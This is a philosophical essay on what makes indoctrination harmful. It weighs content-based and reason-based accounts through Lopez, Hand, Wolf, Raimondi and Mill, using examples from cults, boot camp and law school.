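Lopez accepts that bad content harms many indoctrinated people, perhaps the large majority, but he denies that this explains what is harmful about indoctrination. If the trouble with believing in Koresh is that the belief is false and leads to bad decisions, a successful lie would cause the same trouble. We already have moral rules against lying, so the content-based account gives us no further reason to object to indoctrination.

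Wilson's version of the account, on which indoctrinators teach the uncertain as if it were certain, might seem to escape. Lopez argues that it doesn't:

- If the uncertain claim is false, the person suffers the harm of believing something false, as the victim of a lie does.
- If it is true, then the only bad content is the belief that the claim is certain. But this belief is itself false, so we are back with the harm of being lied to.
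- If nobody could ever show the claim to be false, as with a matter of taste or some theories about God, then Lopez thinks that believing it can't do any harm through its content, because it makes no difference to practical success.

The third step is the weakest. A man may give up marriage and enter a monastery because of a theory about God that nobody could test. The theory has made a great difference to his life and changed what he would count as success. We may not be able to say that it has harmed him, but we can't rule out harm on the grounds that his belief has no practical effects.

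Liars believe that what they say is false, whereas many people who indoctrinate others are sincere, so rules about honesty don't cover them. Lopez's comparison with lying must therefore be that victims of both end up in the same condition. Even then, it isn't clear why a harm must be unique to indoctrination to count. Poisoning and stabbing can both kill, but death is still what is harmful about poisoning. A shared harm may not be enough for Lopez, who wants an objection to indoctrination as such, but someone judging what happened to a particular recruit doesn't need the harm to be unique.

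A defender of the content-based account can also reply that a falsehood the believer can't correct is worse than an ordinary lie. Suppose a sect leader tells two diabetic women that insulin is poison. The first simply believes him. A week later she feels ill, asks a pharmacist, and starts taking insulin again. The second has spent years learning that outsiders lie about medicine to test the faithful. When the pharmacist explains what insulin does, she takes this as further proof of a conspiracy. She is in much greater danger than the first woman, although both began with the same false belief.

 

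The reply distinguishes indoctrination from most lies but not all, since the first woman is as badly off as the second if no pharmacist ever turns up. The defender also has to rely on a consideration from reason-based accounts, because the second woman is in greater danger due to how she holds the belief. The defender can consistently say that resistance to correction makes a bad belief worse but is harmless when the belief is true. On that account, however, training someone never to question a correct principle does no harm.

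### Hand's standard for justified moral rules

Anyone judging whether a value is sound needs a better test than their own approval. Hand (2019) offers one for moral rules in *Moral education and the justification of basic moral standards*, starting from three claims that are hard to reconcile. The first is that moral education aims to get children to subscribe to moral standards and believe them justified. The second is that people reasonably disagree about what morality requires and why. The third is that teaching a standard as justified when people reasonably disagree about it is indoctrination. Together, these claims suggest that nobody can give children a moral education without indoctrinating them.

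Hand's solution is that reasonable disagreement doesn't extend to all of morality, because he thinks a few basic standards have a decisive argument behind them. He counts a disagreement as reasonable only if the evidence leaves the question open. Disagreement among sensible people isn't enough, since they sometimes reason badly.

The argument begins with what the philosopher David Copp calls the problem of sociality, the tendency of human groups to fall into conflict and stop cooperating. Hand traces this tendency to three permanent features of human life. People are roughly equal in strength and intelligence, so each has a reasonable chance of winning a fight and knows that others do too. Their sympathy is limited, and they care less about strangers than about themselves and their families. Resources are moderately scarce, so people have to compete for them. Sympathy and self-interest often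 keep the peace, but not reliably, so people need another motive.

In *A Theory of Moral Education*, Hand says that someone who subscribes to a standard intends to comply with it, feels bad about failing to, and complies out of habit. If the standard is a moral one, she also expects everyone else to comply and supports some punishment for those who don't. Hand thinks that prohibitions on killing and causing harm, stealing and extorting, and lying and cheating are justified, as are requirements to treat others fairly, keep promises and help people in need. He thinks teachers should encourage children to subscribe to these standards. For controversial standards, he recommends nondirective teaching, which leaves children to form their own considered views.

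How a standard should be classified can depend on evidence that is still coming in. Hand classes the prohibition on smacking children as controversial. Doret de Ruyter objected that research had already shown smacking to be ineffective, citing a 2002 meta-analysis by Elizabeth Gershoff. Hand replied that Gershoff herself reported that professionals were divided, and that the study with the largest effect had found an association between smacking and children taking the rule to heart. This research was fairly old by the time his reply was published in 2019, but he also said that he could reclassify the standard without damaging his theory.

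Matthew Clayton and David Stevens raised a different difficulty by asking why we should not indoctrinate children if the point of moral standards is to keep the peace and indoctrination would do that effectively. Hand answers that indoctrination harms children by impeding their ability to think for themselves, so the prohibition on causing harm rules it out. This answer depends on a reason-based account of harm. Hand can use his argument about sociality to show which rules are sound, but he needs something else to explain why it matters how people come to hold them.

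### White's and Tillson's objections

John White and John Tillson, both philosophers of education, object that Hand's argument lacks a foundation. White points out that it assumes human beings should survive, and that one can ask why. Hand replies that he is asking whether someone who already wants things, including safety for herself and those she cares about, has good reason to take up morality as well. He says he never set out to justify every reason for acting. This seems fair, since few people who wonder whether stealing is wrong also wonder whether to stay alive.

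Their other shared objection is more troublesome. White imagines a pupil who agrees that society would collapse if everyone stole, but points out that it won't collapse if he takes some sweets from the newsagent. Hand replies that the argument gives the pupil a reason to become the sort of person who doesn't steal. Once he is that sort of person, his habits and his sense of shame should stop him in the shop. But a cleverer pupil might only pretend to subscribe. Hand offers three considerations against this:

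- If everyone reasoned in this way, cooperation would collapse.
- Pretending is hard work, because people can partly see through one another, especially at home.
- Most people have some sympathy for those they would be cheating.

The first consideration won't worry a free rider who knows that most people don't reason as he does, and the force of the second depends on how good a liar he is. Hand's reply to him must therefore rely largely on sympathy, which gives some people weaker reasons than others, since Hand's own argument assumes that sympathy is limited. Hand gives a strong reason for wanting almost everyone to subscribe to the basic standards, but a required value is one that *everyone* has decisive reason to hold. Whether the basic standards meet that test depends on his reply to the free rider.

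Tillson later objected that a society might be peaceful and productive while keeping slaves or abusing outsiders. Hand replied that people are too nearly equal for any group to hold down another's discontent indefinitely, and that they sometimes sympathize with outsiders. But slavery lasted for centuries in ancient Rome, so the threat of revolt can take a very long time to end oppression. D'Olimpio's *Moral Education within the social contract* challenges the premise that people are roughly equal. If some people are weak enough for others to exploit safely, the argument from sociality gives the least protection to those who most need it.

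Tillson also thinks that teachers should teach some standards that have nothing to do with social peace, such as a prohibition on eating meat. Hand allows for this in principle, since any standard with a sound argument behind it qualifies, but he suspects that the arguments not based on sociality are all controversial at best. So a value that fails the sociality test may still be justified.

White's own proposal is simpler. When three-year-old Jason pushes his little sister over, his mother tells him that he has hurt her, and White thinks this is all the reason Jason needs. Hand replies that he can't see how an argument from other people's wellbeing would work, since limited sympathy makes moral standards necessary in the first place. In *On Justification in Moral Education*, Prendergast (2025) defends White by comparing morality with mathematics. Teachers can give children good reasons to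 believe a theorem without settling whether numbers exist independently of us. They can likewise explain that hitting hurts people without settling what makes moral claims true. If she is right, realists and expressivists can agree that Jason's new value is sound while disagreeing about what makes it sound.

Tillson's alternative is to help children make their moral intuitions and principles consistent. Hand objects that consistency does not justify them. A child whose upbringing has left her appalled by premarital sex and homosexuality may have perfectly consistent views. The same caution applies to graduates of any course in values, including soldiers, whose values may be consistent simply because their training was thorough.

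### Sorting the cases

For the purposes of judging content, a value can fall under one or more of these headings:

| Heading | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| False | It rests on a claim that isn't true. | Devotion to Koresh as the Messiah |
| Destructive | Living by it ruins the person or those around them. | The conviction that one should smoke |
| Contested | Evidence and argument leave more than one verdict plausible. | Prohibitions on smacking or eating meat |
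| Optional | Reasonable people may hold it or lack it, and the difference doesn't show that either is mistaken. | A love of opera; wanting to be a soldier |
| Required | Everyone has decisive reason to hold it. | Refusing to kill or steal, if Hand or White is right |

"Contested" describes the state of the evidence, so a contested value may later turn out to belong under another heading. Unlike in a disagreement over an optional value, one side may be wrong. Two people who disagree about opera can both be right to live as they do, but if animals have a right not to be killed for food, even reasonable people who eat them are making a moral mistake.

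The correct principle counts as required only because it is stipulated to be. Philosophers dispute Kant's categorical imperative, so a real school that trained pupils never to question it would be teaching a contested value as though it were beyond doubt.

Boot camp and law school are harder to place because each instils several values at once. A soldier's willingness to obey lawful orders on duty is optional if the army serves a defensible purpose, but willingness to obey any order is destructive, and the official training is supposed to exclude it. A law student may reasonably come to care about defending unpopular clients, which is also optional. It is contested whether she should withhold the photograph from opposing counsel, and she could become an excellent defender of unpopular clients while still thinking she ought to hand it over.

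## Testing for damage to reasoning

If a soldier's willingness to obey lawful orders is a defensible value, its content can't explain any harm that boot camp did him. But the training may also have affected how he thinks. On a reason-based account, that effect is the harm, and it could occur even if everything he learned was true.

### Three kinds of damage

Some philosophers think that indoctrination destroys a capacity or keeps it from growing. Lopez finds this view in Hare and Kilpatrick. For Hare, the indoctrinated person can no longer appraise or revise their beliefs. Lopez compares this to losing a foot. The loss is bad because the person can't walk, but it also leaves them incomplete, which matters regardless of where they wanted to go. The injury can also spread, since the rest of the body suffers from getting less exercise. Similarly, a person who can't think critically about one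 subject may get worse at thinking about others, which makes them easier for the next manipulator to exploit.

Charlene Tan defines indoctrination as "the paralysis of one's intellectual imagination". Its signs are that people can't rationally justify their beliefs or values and can't consider alternatives. Lopez remarks that dead and sleeping people would meet this definition. Most law school graduates wouldn't count as indoctrinated, because a zealous advocate spends much of her working day thinking of alternatives to the other side's story.

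A more modest view is that indoctrinated people can still reason but can't reach certain conclusions. Harvey Siegel describes this condition in the first person, in a passage Lopez quotes: "I am in an important sense the prisoner of my convictions". Such a person can't settle questions impartially by thinking them over, decide whether his convictions ought to be what they are, or change them for good reasons even if there are some. Since he isn't disposed to look for reasons, he also doesn't realize what he is missing.

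Siegel calls this a loss of autonomy, but most of what he describes is an inability to reason one's way out. Lopez asks what good reason anyone would have to change a conviction unless it were false or useless, and suspects that Siegel is really objecting to bad content. Siegel may instead mean that we should hold all our views tentatively because we are hardly ever certain of them, but Lopez thinks this would only repeat Wilson's content-based objection.

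But Lopez's question has an answer if the conviction is an optional value. A soldier whose mother falls ill may have good reason to stop putting his unit first, although his loyalty was never a mistake. If he can't take that reason seriously, Siegel's description fits him even though nothing is wrong with the content of his loyalty.

Another complaint is that indoctrination bypasses reason. A law student who takes up zealous advocacy because her professor mocked her scruples has acquired a value without anyone giving her a reason to hold it. Lopez replies that if he could tap someone on the head with a magic wand and give her a balanced, undogmatic understanding of something, he can't see how this would harm her, though it might show a lack of respect for her autonomy. He relies on Flew's point that how someone reaches a state of mind doesn't matter. He grants, for the sake of argument, that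 reasoning is the better route when it is available, but he thinks it often isn't. People can accept a historical date simply by seeing that they should, but they can rarely acquire a value that way, just as they can rarely stop biting their nails by deciding to.

The complaint about bypassing a person's reasoning may well describe a wrong, but it is the weakest of the three as an account of damage. It concerns how the person acquired the value, and she may reason just as well afterwards. Someone who comes to love poetry by hearing it read well hasn't reasoned her way to that love either, and she can think as clearly as before.

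### How an instilled value steers reasoning

To decide whether training has damaged someone's reasoning, we need to know what role an instilled value plays in that reasoning. Suppose the fire guard has finished his training, and the captain hammers on the door again.

The guard now starts from the premise that orders outrank his own sense of the situation. Lopez thinks that an indoctrinated value works like a first premise, which people reason from but seldom question. It determines how much weight the guard gives his other reasons. He still notices that the man is a captain, that there is no real danger and that he would rather not be shouted at. Before training, these considerations were a good case for opening the door, but now a name missing from a list outweighs them all.

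The premise also determines what he accepts as evidence. He used to take the captain's familiar face as evidence that the captain had business in the barracks. Now he takes it as evidence only of who the captain is, because being known to the instructors doesn't put anyone on the list. The rest of his reasoning is ordinary. Only people on the list may come in, the captain isn't on it, so the captain may not come in.

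A first premise can also lead people to dismiss criticism of it. Orwell's Party member rejected Goldstein for contradicting Big Brother about the sum of two and two. Lopez sets out the reasoning as a *reductio*, an argument that rejects an assumption because it leads to a contradiction. If Goldstein spoke the truth as well as Big Brother, four would equal five. Lopez admits that this shows only that Goldstein is wrong at least once, and he might still be worth hearing on other subjects. Dismissing him altogether requires a further premise, such as that anyone who disagrees with Big Brother is a liar, which Big Brother would readily supply. This gap is useful to a judge, because trainees who are taught only a value can still learn something from critics, but they lose much of that ability if they are also taught that critics are wicked or stupid.

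The filtering may cover only part of a person's life. In another of Lopez's examples, a man refuses when someone tells him to skip Confession, and no amount of evidence changes his mind, but he would never take his priest's advice about tax. Lopez also cites Tan's argument that no evidence is neutral, since people count facts as evidence only in light of commitments they already have. Lopez doesn't go that far, but he thinks indoctrinated people still reason, towards some conclusions and away from others.

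### The objection that only bad values do damage

If Lopez is right about this, the lost foot is a misleading comparison. He offers a different one, in which the indoctrinator has put a high fence around a dark thicket of confusion. The fence limits where people can go, but nobody whose reason worked properly would have gone into the thicket anyway. He introduces the fence when discussing Kant's categorical imperative, and later defends boot camp and law school by comparing the values they instil with loyalty to friends. Together, his arguments run roughly as follows:

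1. A person indoctrinated in a value can still reason. The value only makes some conclusions hard or impossible for them to reach.
2. If the value is correct, sound reasoning would never have reached those conclusions.
3. Keeping people from conclusions that sound reasoning would never reach does no damage to their reasoning.
4. Every strongly held value closes off conclusions in this way, including values that nobody indoctrinated, such as loyalty to friends.
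5. Loyalty to friends does not impair anyone's reasoning.
6. So closing off conclusions damages a person's reasoning only if the content of the value is bad.

If the conclusion is true, reason-based accounts add nothing once we have decided that a value is defensible. But the fence argument, in steps 2 and 3, is about *correct* values, whereas the conclusion covers every value that isn't bad. Many of those values are optional, and their alternatives are not mistakes. So the fence argument can't support the whole conclusion, and the comparison with friendship has to support the rest.

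### Fencing off mistakes

The fence argument is most convincing for required values. Few of us think less of a woman's reasoning because she can't seriously consider torturing her neighbour's cat. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that responsible parents must put some possibilities out of their children's psychological reach. Many parents try to raise children who regard everyone as entitled to consideration. If they succeed, the children grow up unable to take thoroughgoing egoism seriously as a way to live. It would be odd to tell these parents they had damaged their children's minds.

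But crude training meant to block bad arguments can block good ones too. Suppose pupils learn to ask "what if everyone did that?" One of them wants to be a dentist, but she gives up the idea because if everyone became a dentist, nobody would grow food. Kant's principle doesn't forbid dentistry, and a teacher could easily show her that she has misapplied it, but her school has taught her to treat that sort of correction as a temptation. Her training has kept her from a sound conclusion even though the principle is true.

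Lopez could answer that she has learned a false principle that resembles the true one. That answer is reasonable, but the fence argument then applies to fewer real cases, since few people pass on a moral principle with all its qualifications.

Instilling a value may close off one subject and leave the rest of a person's thinking intact, but it may also make them worse at reasoning in general. To find out which, we have to measure how the training affects the people who go through it. Defenders of reason-based accounts have other replies, including that a person may hold a true principle without understanding why it is true.

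### Wolf on being unable to do otherwise

The philosopher Susan Wolf provides the strongest independent support for the fence argument. She asks whether people who can't help acting well are any less free. In *Freedom Within Reason*, reviewed by Fischer and Ravizza (1992) in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, she argues that the freedom we need for moral responsibility is the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. She sums this up as an ability to act in accordance with "the True and the Good".

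In Wolf's main example, a woman sees a boy drowning and jumps in to save him without deliberating. Because she understands the situation so well and her moral commitment is so strong, she could not have done anything else. Wolf thinks we should still praise her. To be able to do otherwise, she would need the ability to act against all her reasons, and Wolf asks why anybody would want such an ability.

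Wolf treats bad actions differently. Paul Russell (2024), in *Deep Responsibility and “Morality”*, recounts her example of JoJo, whose father, a brutal dictator, indoctrinated him with his own values. JoJo grows up as cruel as his father and can't see that this is wrong or correct it. Wolf thinks he doesn't deserve blame, because he couldn't do the right thing for the right reasons. She therefore holds that people deserve blame only if they could have done otherwise, but can deserve praise even if they couldn't, an asymmetry she admits is "curious". According to Russell, the philosopher Gary Watson knew of only two people who held this view, Wolf and Dana Nelkin.

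If Wolf is right about the swimmer, people seem to lose no freedom worth having when good training makes cruelty unthinkable to them. Wolf's conclusion is close to what Lopez says about the fence, though Wolf has no interest in defending indoctrination.

Fischer and Ravizza object to the asymmetry with a case they call "Villain". Joe decides to push a child off a pier. Max has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that will force him to go through with it if he wavers. Joe doesn't waver, so Max never uses the device, and the child drowns. Joe could not have done otherwise, but he is surely to blame. A defender of Wolf could reply that nothing in Joe's psychology made the act inevitable. Fischer and Ravizza then change the case so that the device would give Joe an irresistible desire to push the child if he started to reconsider. Joe still acts on his own plan and still seems blameworthy.

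"Villain" is a good objection to what Wolf says about blame. It doesn't affect the swimmer example, and Fischer and Ravizza agree that people can deserve praise for good actions they could not have avoided. If we wanted only to show that someone who is unable to act badly can still act freely and well, we could rely on the swimmer example without the asymmetry.

Another of their cases is more troublesome for the fence argument. Martha rescues a drowning child because Maxine is controlling her decisions through a device in her brain. Martha does exactly what Wolf's swimmer does, but Fischer and Ravizza think she is presumably not responsible for it. Wolf can agree, because Martha isn't acting for the right reasons. But then it isn't enough that a person reaches correct conclusions and can't reach any others. It also matters whether she rejects the others because she sees what is wrong with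 them or only because something stops her from accepting them. A pupil who has learned to regard doubts about Kant as temptations might resemble either the swimmer or Martha, and we can't tell which from the fact that the principle is true.

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid was stricter. An ancient author had said of the Roman statesman Cato that "he was good because he could not be otherwise". Paul Russell reports that Reid thought this, if literally true, praised Cato's constitution rather than Cato, because Cato had no more made his constitution than he had made himself. Reid's standard seems too strict, because it implies that the more reliably decent people become, the less credit they deserve for it.

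Wolf's conclusion is about freedom and responsibility, and people can be fully responsible for their actions while reasoning less well than they once did. Fischer and Ravizza's later work is more useful here. As Paul Russell describes it, they argue that we excuse addicts and kleptomaniacs because their rational powers are impaired, regardless of whether they could have done otherwise. If so, a judge should look more at how well a graduate recognizes and responds to reasons than at which conclusions she can't reach. Wolf would probably not object. A review of *Freedom Within Reason* quotes her as saying that we should cultivate "an open and active mind" to appreciate the True and the Good.

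### Fencing off good options

Wolf's account no longer supports instilling a value when that value is optional. She accepts what she calls Normative Pluralism, which Fischer and Ravizza describe as the view that reason constrains our values without completely settling them. Sometimes several courses of action are right, and a responsible person must be able to appreciate the reasons for each. Wolf doesn't require awareness of every reason, only enough for the purposes at hand. But someone who can see no merit in any reasonable life except his own seems to lack an ability Wolf considers important.

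Suppose a sergeant is near the end of his enlistment, and his sister asks him to come home and run a restaurant with her. He likes cooking, his knees hurt, and she could use the help. Staying in the army and leaving would both be good choices. But his training has taught him so thoroughly to put his unit first that every reason for leaving seems self-indulgent to him, and he turns her down without really considering it. The fence argument doesn't apply to him, because the option his training closed off is as good as the one he took, and sound reasoning could have led him to it.

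Lopez therefore makes a separate claim to cover optional values. In a pluralistic democracy, he says, many sets of values can lead to a good life, and each comes with its own way of reasoning and interpreting evidence. Everyone has to start from some set of values, and any starting point makes some conclusions hard to reach. So the fact that someone can't easily reason to "any non-false conclusion whatsoever" doesn't show that their reason is impaired.

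This is true, and it rules out a reason-based account that treats every closed-off option as an injury. But closing off an option can still be harmful. Nobody can speak every language, but making a Welsh speaker forget her Welsh would damage her. The sergeant may have lost an ability in the same way, if he could have weighed his sister's offer fairly before he enlisted.

Training can also let someone reach conclusions he couldn't reach before. The sergeant may now see why he should risk his life for a man he can't stand, which would have made no sense to him at eighteen. Anyone who counts only the options the sergeant has lost will get a lopsided picture of what happened to his reasoning.

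The fence argument doesn't fit contested values either. Whether a law student loses anything by becoming unable to consider handing over the photograph depends on whether she should hand it over. Informed people disagree about that, so we can't call the fence harmless.

### Whether loyalty to friends is a fair comparison

Lopez also argues that values like the sergeant's are no more restrictive than values we all have. Lopez takes facts about his friends' welfare as reasons to act. As far as he knows, nobody indoctrinated him to do this, but changing his mind about it would take a lot of time and effort, and he would probably hold out even against evidence that his friends didn't deserve his loyalty. Other reasonable people care less about their friends than he does. None of this makes us think his ability to reason is impaired.

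Friendship may impair our reasoning, though. We expect a judge to step aside when her friend is on trial, because we think the friendship will make it harder for her to assess the evidence. A defender of the reason-based account could say that loyalty does some damage to our reasoning but that friendship is worth it. The comparison would then suggest that the sergeant's training might have been worth the damage, not that it did no damage.

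Even if friendship does no damage, the comparison holds only if the instilled value is about as strong as friendship and as easy to give up. People often fall out with their friends, and few need professional help to do so, whereas boot camp is supposed to change recruits permanently. Lopez rightly replies that indoctrination doesn't have to be unbreakable, since people talk sensibly about "breaking" someone's indoctrination or "deprogramming" them. He also says that the values of soldiers and lawyers are more limited than a cult's, and that people balance them against their other values. He concludes that the professional cases differ from the cult in degree and not in kind. But differences of degree can matter a lot for harm, because they can determine whether a person is able to give up the value at all.

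There are also differences other than strength. Suppose a woman is 95 per cent sure that a friend is honest, or odds of 19 to 1. Money goes missing after he visits her, and she thinks this is ten times as likely if he is dishonest as if he is honest. She should divide the odds by ten, which gives 1.9 to 1, or about 66 per cent. If she then makes a second, unrelated discovery of the same weight, the odds fall to 0.19 to 1, or about 16 per cent, so two pieces of evidence are enough to overturn her strong trust.

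Now suppose that the cult recruit is also 95 per cent sure that her leader is honest, but has learned that his enemies will forge evidence against him whether he is honest or not. Damaging evidence therefore seems equally likely to her either way, so her odds stay at 19 to 1 however much of it she sees. She began no more confident than the woman with the missing money. Her trust is hard to shift because the lesson about enemies changed what she accepts as evidence.

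Friends can also get into this state. If a man dismisses every accusation against his friend as the work of jealous people, he has gone beyond loyalty, and most of us would say that affection has clouded his judgement. So Lopez's comparison works only for trainees whose values still respond to evidence and other reasons, as most friendships do. Whether it works for a particular trainee doesn't depend on whether the value is good.

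Suppose someone who knows the sergeant well asks him what reasons there are to go home. If he can say that his sister needs him and that he would enjoy the work, and still decides to stay, his loyalty works much as friendship does. But he may answer that only a weak man would be tempted, and treat every further reason for leaving as a sign of his own weakness. He is then reasoning about his unit as the recruit reasons about her leader, even though his unit deserves his loyalty.

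## What reason-based accounts can say when the values are sound

Suppose a school teaches a pupil a true moral principle, along with every qualification, so that she never misapplies it. The school also teaches her to regard any doubt about the principle as a temptation. If the fence argument is right, she has lost nothing, because her schooling has closed off only mistaken conclusions. Defenders of reason-based accounts can still object that she would hold the principle just as firmly if it were false, that her teachers could easily have been wrong, that she doesn't understand why the principle is true, and that she may start to treat other doubts the same way.

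A judge has to work out whether each complaint describes something bad that has already happened to the pupil, something bad that might happen to her, or something good that she lacks.

### Keeping a value whatever the evidence

Several recent philosophers think the main trouble with indoctrinated people is that they no longer respond to reasons. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena define indoctrination as teaching that produces closed-minded belief. Ranalli defines it similarly and argues in *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination* that people can be as closed-minded about liberal democracy as about fascism. Raimondi builds on the work of Gideon Yaffe, who thinks an indoctrinator controls which facts a person treats as reasons and what she takes them to be reasons for, and steps in whenever she begins to change.

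In Raimondi's main example, a brother and sister who have grown up devoted to a dictator come across a pamphlet about his lies and crimes. The brother skims it and throws it away because he thinks everybody knows how brilliant the leader is. The sister reads every word and ends up more devoted. She reads that many of her countrymen feel oppressed and concludes that they most need discipline, and when she reads that the leader has abused his power, she admires his strength.

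The leader in this example is a criminal, so a content-based account can explain what has gone wrong. But suppose he is honest and a foreign enemy has invented every accusation. The siblings would then be right about him, and they would react to the pamphlet exactly as before. Raimondi can still call their reasoning defective, because her standard is that people should base their beliefs on the relevant evidence they have, whether or not the beliefs are true. She makes an exception for people with a good reason to distrust the evidence. If the siblings know that the enemy prints new lies every month, throwing the pamphlet away is sensible. Whether they are reasoning badly therefore depends on their grounds for distrust, which we can assess without deciding whether the leader is good.

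When a value rests on a factual claim, we can quantify the difference between someone who responds to evidence and someone who doesn't. According to Lopez, recruits learn to rank orders above common sense on the theory that common sense gets soldiers killed. Imagine two sergeants, Ruth and Dan, who are both 95 per cent confident of this theory. Two investigators, studying different wars, then each find that soldiers who followed orders against their own judgement died more often than those who didn't. Suppose each finding is twenty times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true.

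Ruth takes the inquiries at face value. Dan learned during training that people who write such reports have never served and will blame discipline for anything. He therefore thinks they would have reached much the same conclusion whether the theory is true or false, and treats each finding as only 1.05 times as likely if it is false.

| | Ruth | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that the theory is true, at the start | 19 to 1 (95%) | 19 to 1 (95%) |
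| Each finding divides the odds by | 20 | 1.05 |
| After one inquiry | 0.95 to 1 (about 49%) | 18.1 to 1 (about 94.8%) |
| After both inquiries | 0.0475 to 1 (about 4.5%) | 17.2 to 1 (about 94.5%) |

Ruth has almost given up the theory, while Dan's confidence has hardly changed. But if nobody ever finds evidence of this kind, both sergeants will obey the same orders with the same 95 per cent confidence until they retire. Is Dan still worse off than Ruth?

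On a comparative account of harm, Dan isn't harmed, because his life has gone just as it would have without the lesson about report writers. The alternative is to say that his condition is bad for him even if it never has bad effects. Suppose a woman has lost the feeling in her left hand but never touches anything hot or sharp. Most of us would say that something is wrong with her hand, mainly because people do burn their hands. If we knew that she never would, the numbness would matter less, but it would still matter a little, since she can no longer enjoy the feel of things. Similarly, whether Dan's condition is bad for him depends on whether responding to evidence has value apart from the mistakes it prevents. Many philosophers think it does. A judge can agree with them, but she should admit that she is relying on a view about what a good life includes, and that Dan may not share it. Otherwise,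 she should say that his training has exposed him to a risk.

A defect like Dan's is much more likely to have an effect if the value is optional, because people often have good reasons to give up an optional value, such as falling in love with someone who lives abroad. The sergeant who turned down his sister's restaurant without really considering it has already failed to respond to a good reason, so he has actually lost something. How much he has lost depends on what he would have decided after thinking about it. If he would have stayed in the army anyway, he lost the chance to decide fairly, but he didn't miss out on a better life.

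Values can also outlast the evidence in a way the table doesn't capture. Ruth may now be convinced that the theory is false and still treat a written order as settling the matter, because she has come to care about following orders for its own sake. That caring doesn't respond to evidence as her beliefs do. This isn't always a defect, since few parents would love their children less on learning that parenthood makes people unhappy. It looks worse in Ruth's case, because she now has good reason to think her habit gets people killed.

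A graduate may offer her own history as proof that she can still change her mind. A soldier from a Quaker family, for example, might say that nobody can accuse her of believing what she was brought up to believe. DiPaolo (2020) calls this the conversion defence. He accepts that it can answer criticism of a belief's origin, but he argues that people who say "you were just raised to believe that" are often complaining that someone is closed-minded now. Converts may be more vulnerable to this complaint, because they feel entitled to stop listening after changing their minds once. DiPaolo compares them to people who do a good deed and then feel free to behave a little worse.

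However, a graduate who dismisses a critic may simply dislike the critic. According to Big Think, Ranalli advises people talking to the indoctrinated to make them feel safe enough to doubt, because contempt only confirms what they already suspect about outsiders. A sergeant who snaps at a hostile journalist therefore shows very little about how he responds to reasons, and his response to his sister is a better test.

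### Trainers who are sometimes wrong

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they can't be mistaken. Trainers who close people's minds to objections make the same assumption. Lopez replies that this sort of argument is only prudential, since it succeeds "only because we are creatures prone to mistakes in judgment." That is true, but trainers are also prone to such mistakes, so it matters how much harm their mistakes could do.

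Suppose trainers instil values that rest on theories like the one the sergeants learned, and 95 per cent of those theories are true. Then 50 out of a thousand trainees have learned a false theory. Suppose also that all 50 will eventually encounter two pieces of evidence against their theory. A trainee whose theory is true may encounter the same kind of evidence through bad luck, but the chance is only one in twenty for each piece.

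If everybody reasons like Dan, the 50 stay mistaken for life, whereas they find out if everybody reasons like Ruth. But with Ruth's openness, about two of the 950 trainees with true theories will meet both pieces of misleading evidence and give up something true. About 90 more will meet one piece and end up close to undecided.

This tradeoff is worthwhile if a lifelong mistake is much worse than a period of doubt. It might not be in combat, where a moment's doubt can be fatal. The figures also rest on the assumption that mistakes last unless outside evidence corrects them, which isn't always true. Raimondi imagines church leaders who indoctrinate their followers to strive for purity. In time the followers notice that the leaders are not especially pure, and they leave to found a stricter church. Similarly, a soldier might report a corrupt commander out of the loyalty to his unit that the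 army taught him.

Whatever the drawbacks amount to, they are drawbacks of the practice as a whole. The 50 trainees who learned something false are irrelevant to whether closing the mind of one of the 950 whose theory is true harmed *him*. A vaccine with a rare side effect doesn't harm the children who don't get the side effect. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein has argued that exposing someone to a risk is itself a harm. If she is right, the trainers did harm this trainee slightly. Even if she is wrong, he may still have the same complaint as the drunken surgeon's patient.

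The judge is fallible too, and when she decides that a soldier's loyalty is defensible, she may be no better placed to know than the people who trained him. If she is only 90 per cent sure, she should allow for a one-in-ten chance that he is stuck with a bad value, which makes any closed-mindedness she finds in him more serious.

### Holding a truth without understanding it

Later in the *Meno*, Socrates points out that a man with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will guide people as well as a man who knows the way. Meno wonders why people value knowledge more than true opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which were said to run away unless someone tied them down. True opinions do nothing but good while they stay, he says, but they soon escape from the mind unless a person ties them down by working out why they are true.

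This argument is awkward to use against indoctrination, because indoctrinated people's opinions are stable too. Plato seems to admire something similar in the *Republic*, where Socrates compares educating soldiers to dyeing wool. A good dyer prepares the wool so carefully that washing can't remove the colour, and the city should educate its soldiers so that pleasure, pain, fear and desire can't remove their beliefs about what they should fear. If we valued understanding only because it makes true opinions stable, thorough training would do just as well.

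Understanding is also useful when circumstances change. Suppose a flood carries away the bridge on the road to Larissa. The man who has only a true opinion about the road is stuck, while someone who knows the country can look for another way across. A pupil who has learned a moral principle by rote is similarly stuck when she meets a case her teachers never mentioned.

Alison Hills gives a more exact account of moral understanding in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). On her account, someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, work out from the reasons that the action is wrong, and do all this for similar actions whose details differ. Hills imagines Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat and has begun to wonder whether it is wrong. A reliable friend tells her that it is, and Eleanor believes her. If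 the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she can't justify herself to anyone who asks, and she would have to go back to her friend to find out whether eating oysters is wrong too. Hills also thinks that people who act rightly on someone else's word are not acting for the reasons that make the action right, so their actions have less moral worth.

If we ask for too much explanation, hardly anybody will count as understanding their values. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that it is wrong to do so. Huck could not explain why helping Jim is right, but Arpaly thinks he acts for a good reason, because he has come to see Jim as a person. A soldier may be hopeless at defending loyalty in an essay but notice at once which of his comrades needs help and which needs to be left alone. He is much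 better off than Eleanor, who has only a conclusion.

Mill thought that people hold even a true opinion as "a dead dogma, not a living truth" if nobody ever challenges it. He meant partly that they don't know the grounds for it, because someone who has heard only one side of a question knows little even of that side. This describes the pupil who has learned to avoid doubts about her principle. Mill also meant that the opinion loses its meaning and no longer affects what people do. His example is Christians who agree that they should love their neighbours as themselves and give to the poor, but live much as everybody else does. Successful value training does affect what people do, so any that these Christians received failed. The fire guard may be unable to defend written orders, but they determine what he does whenever someone knocks on the door.

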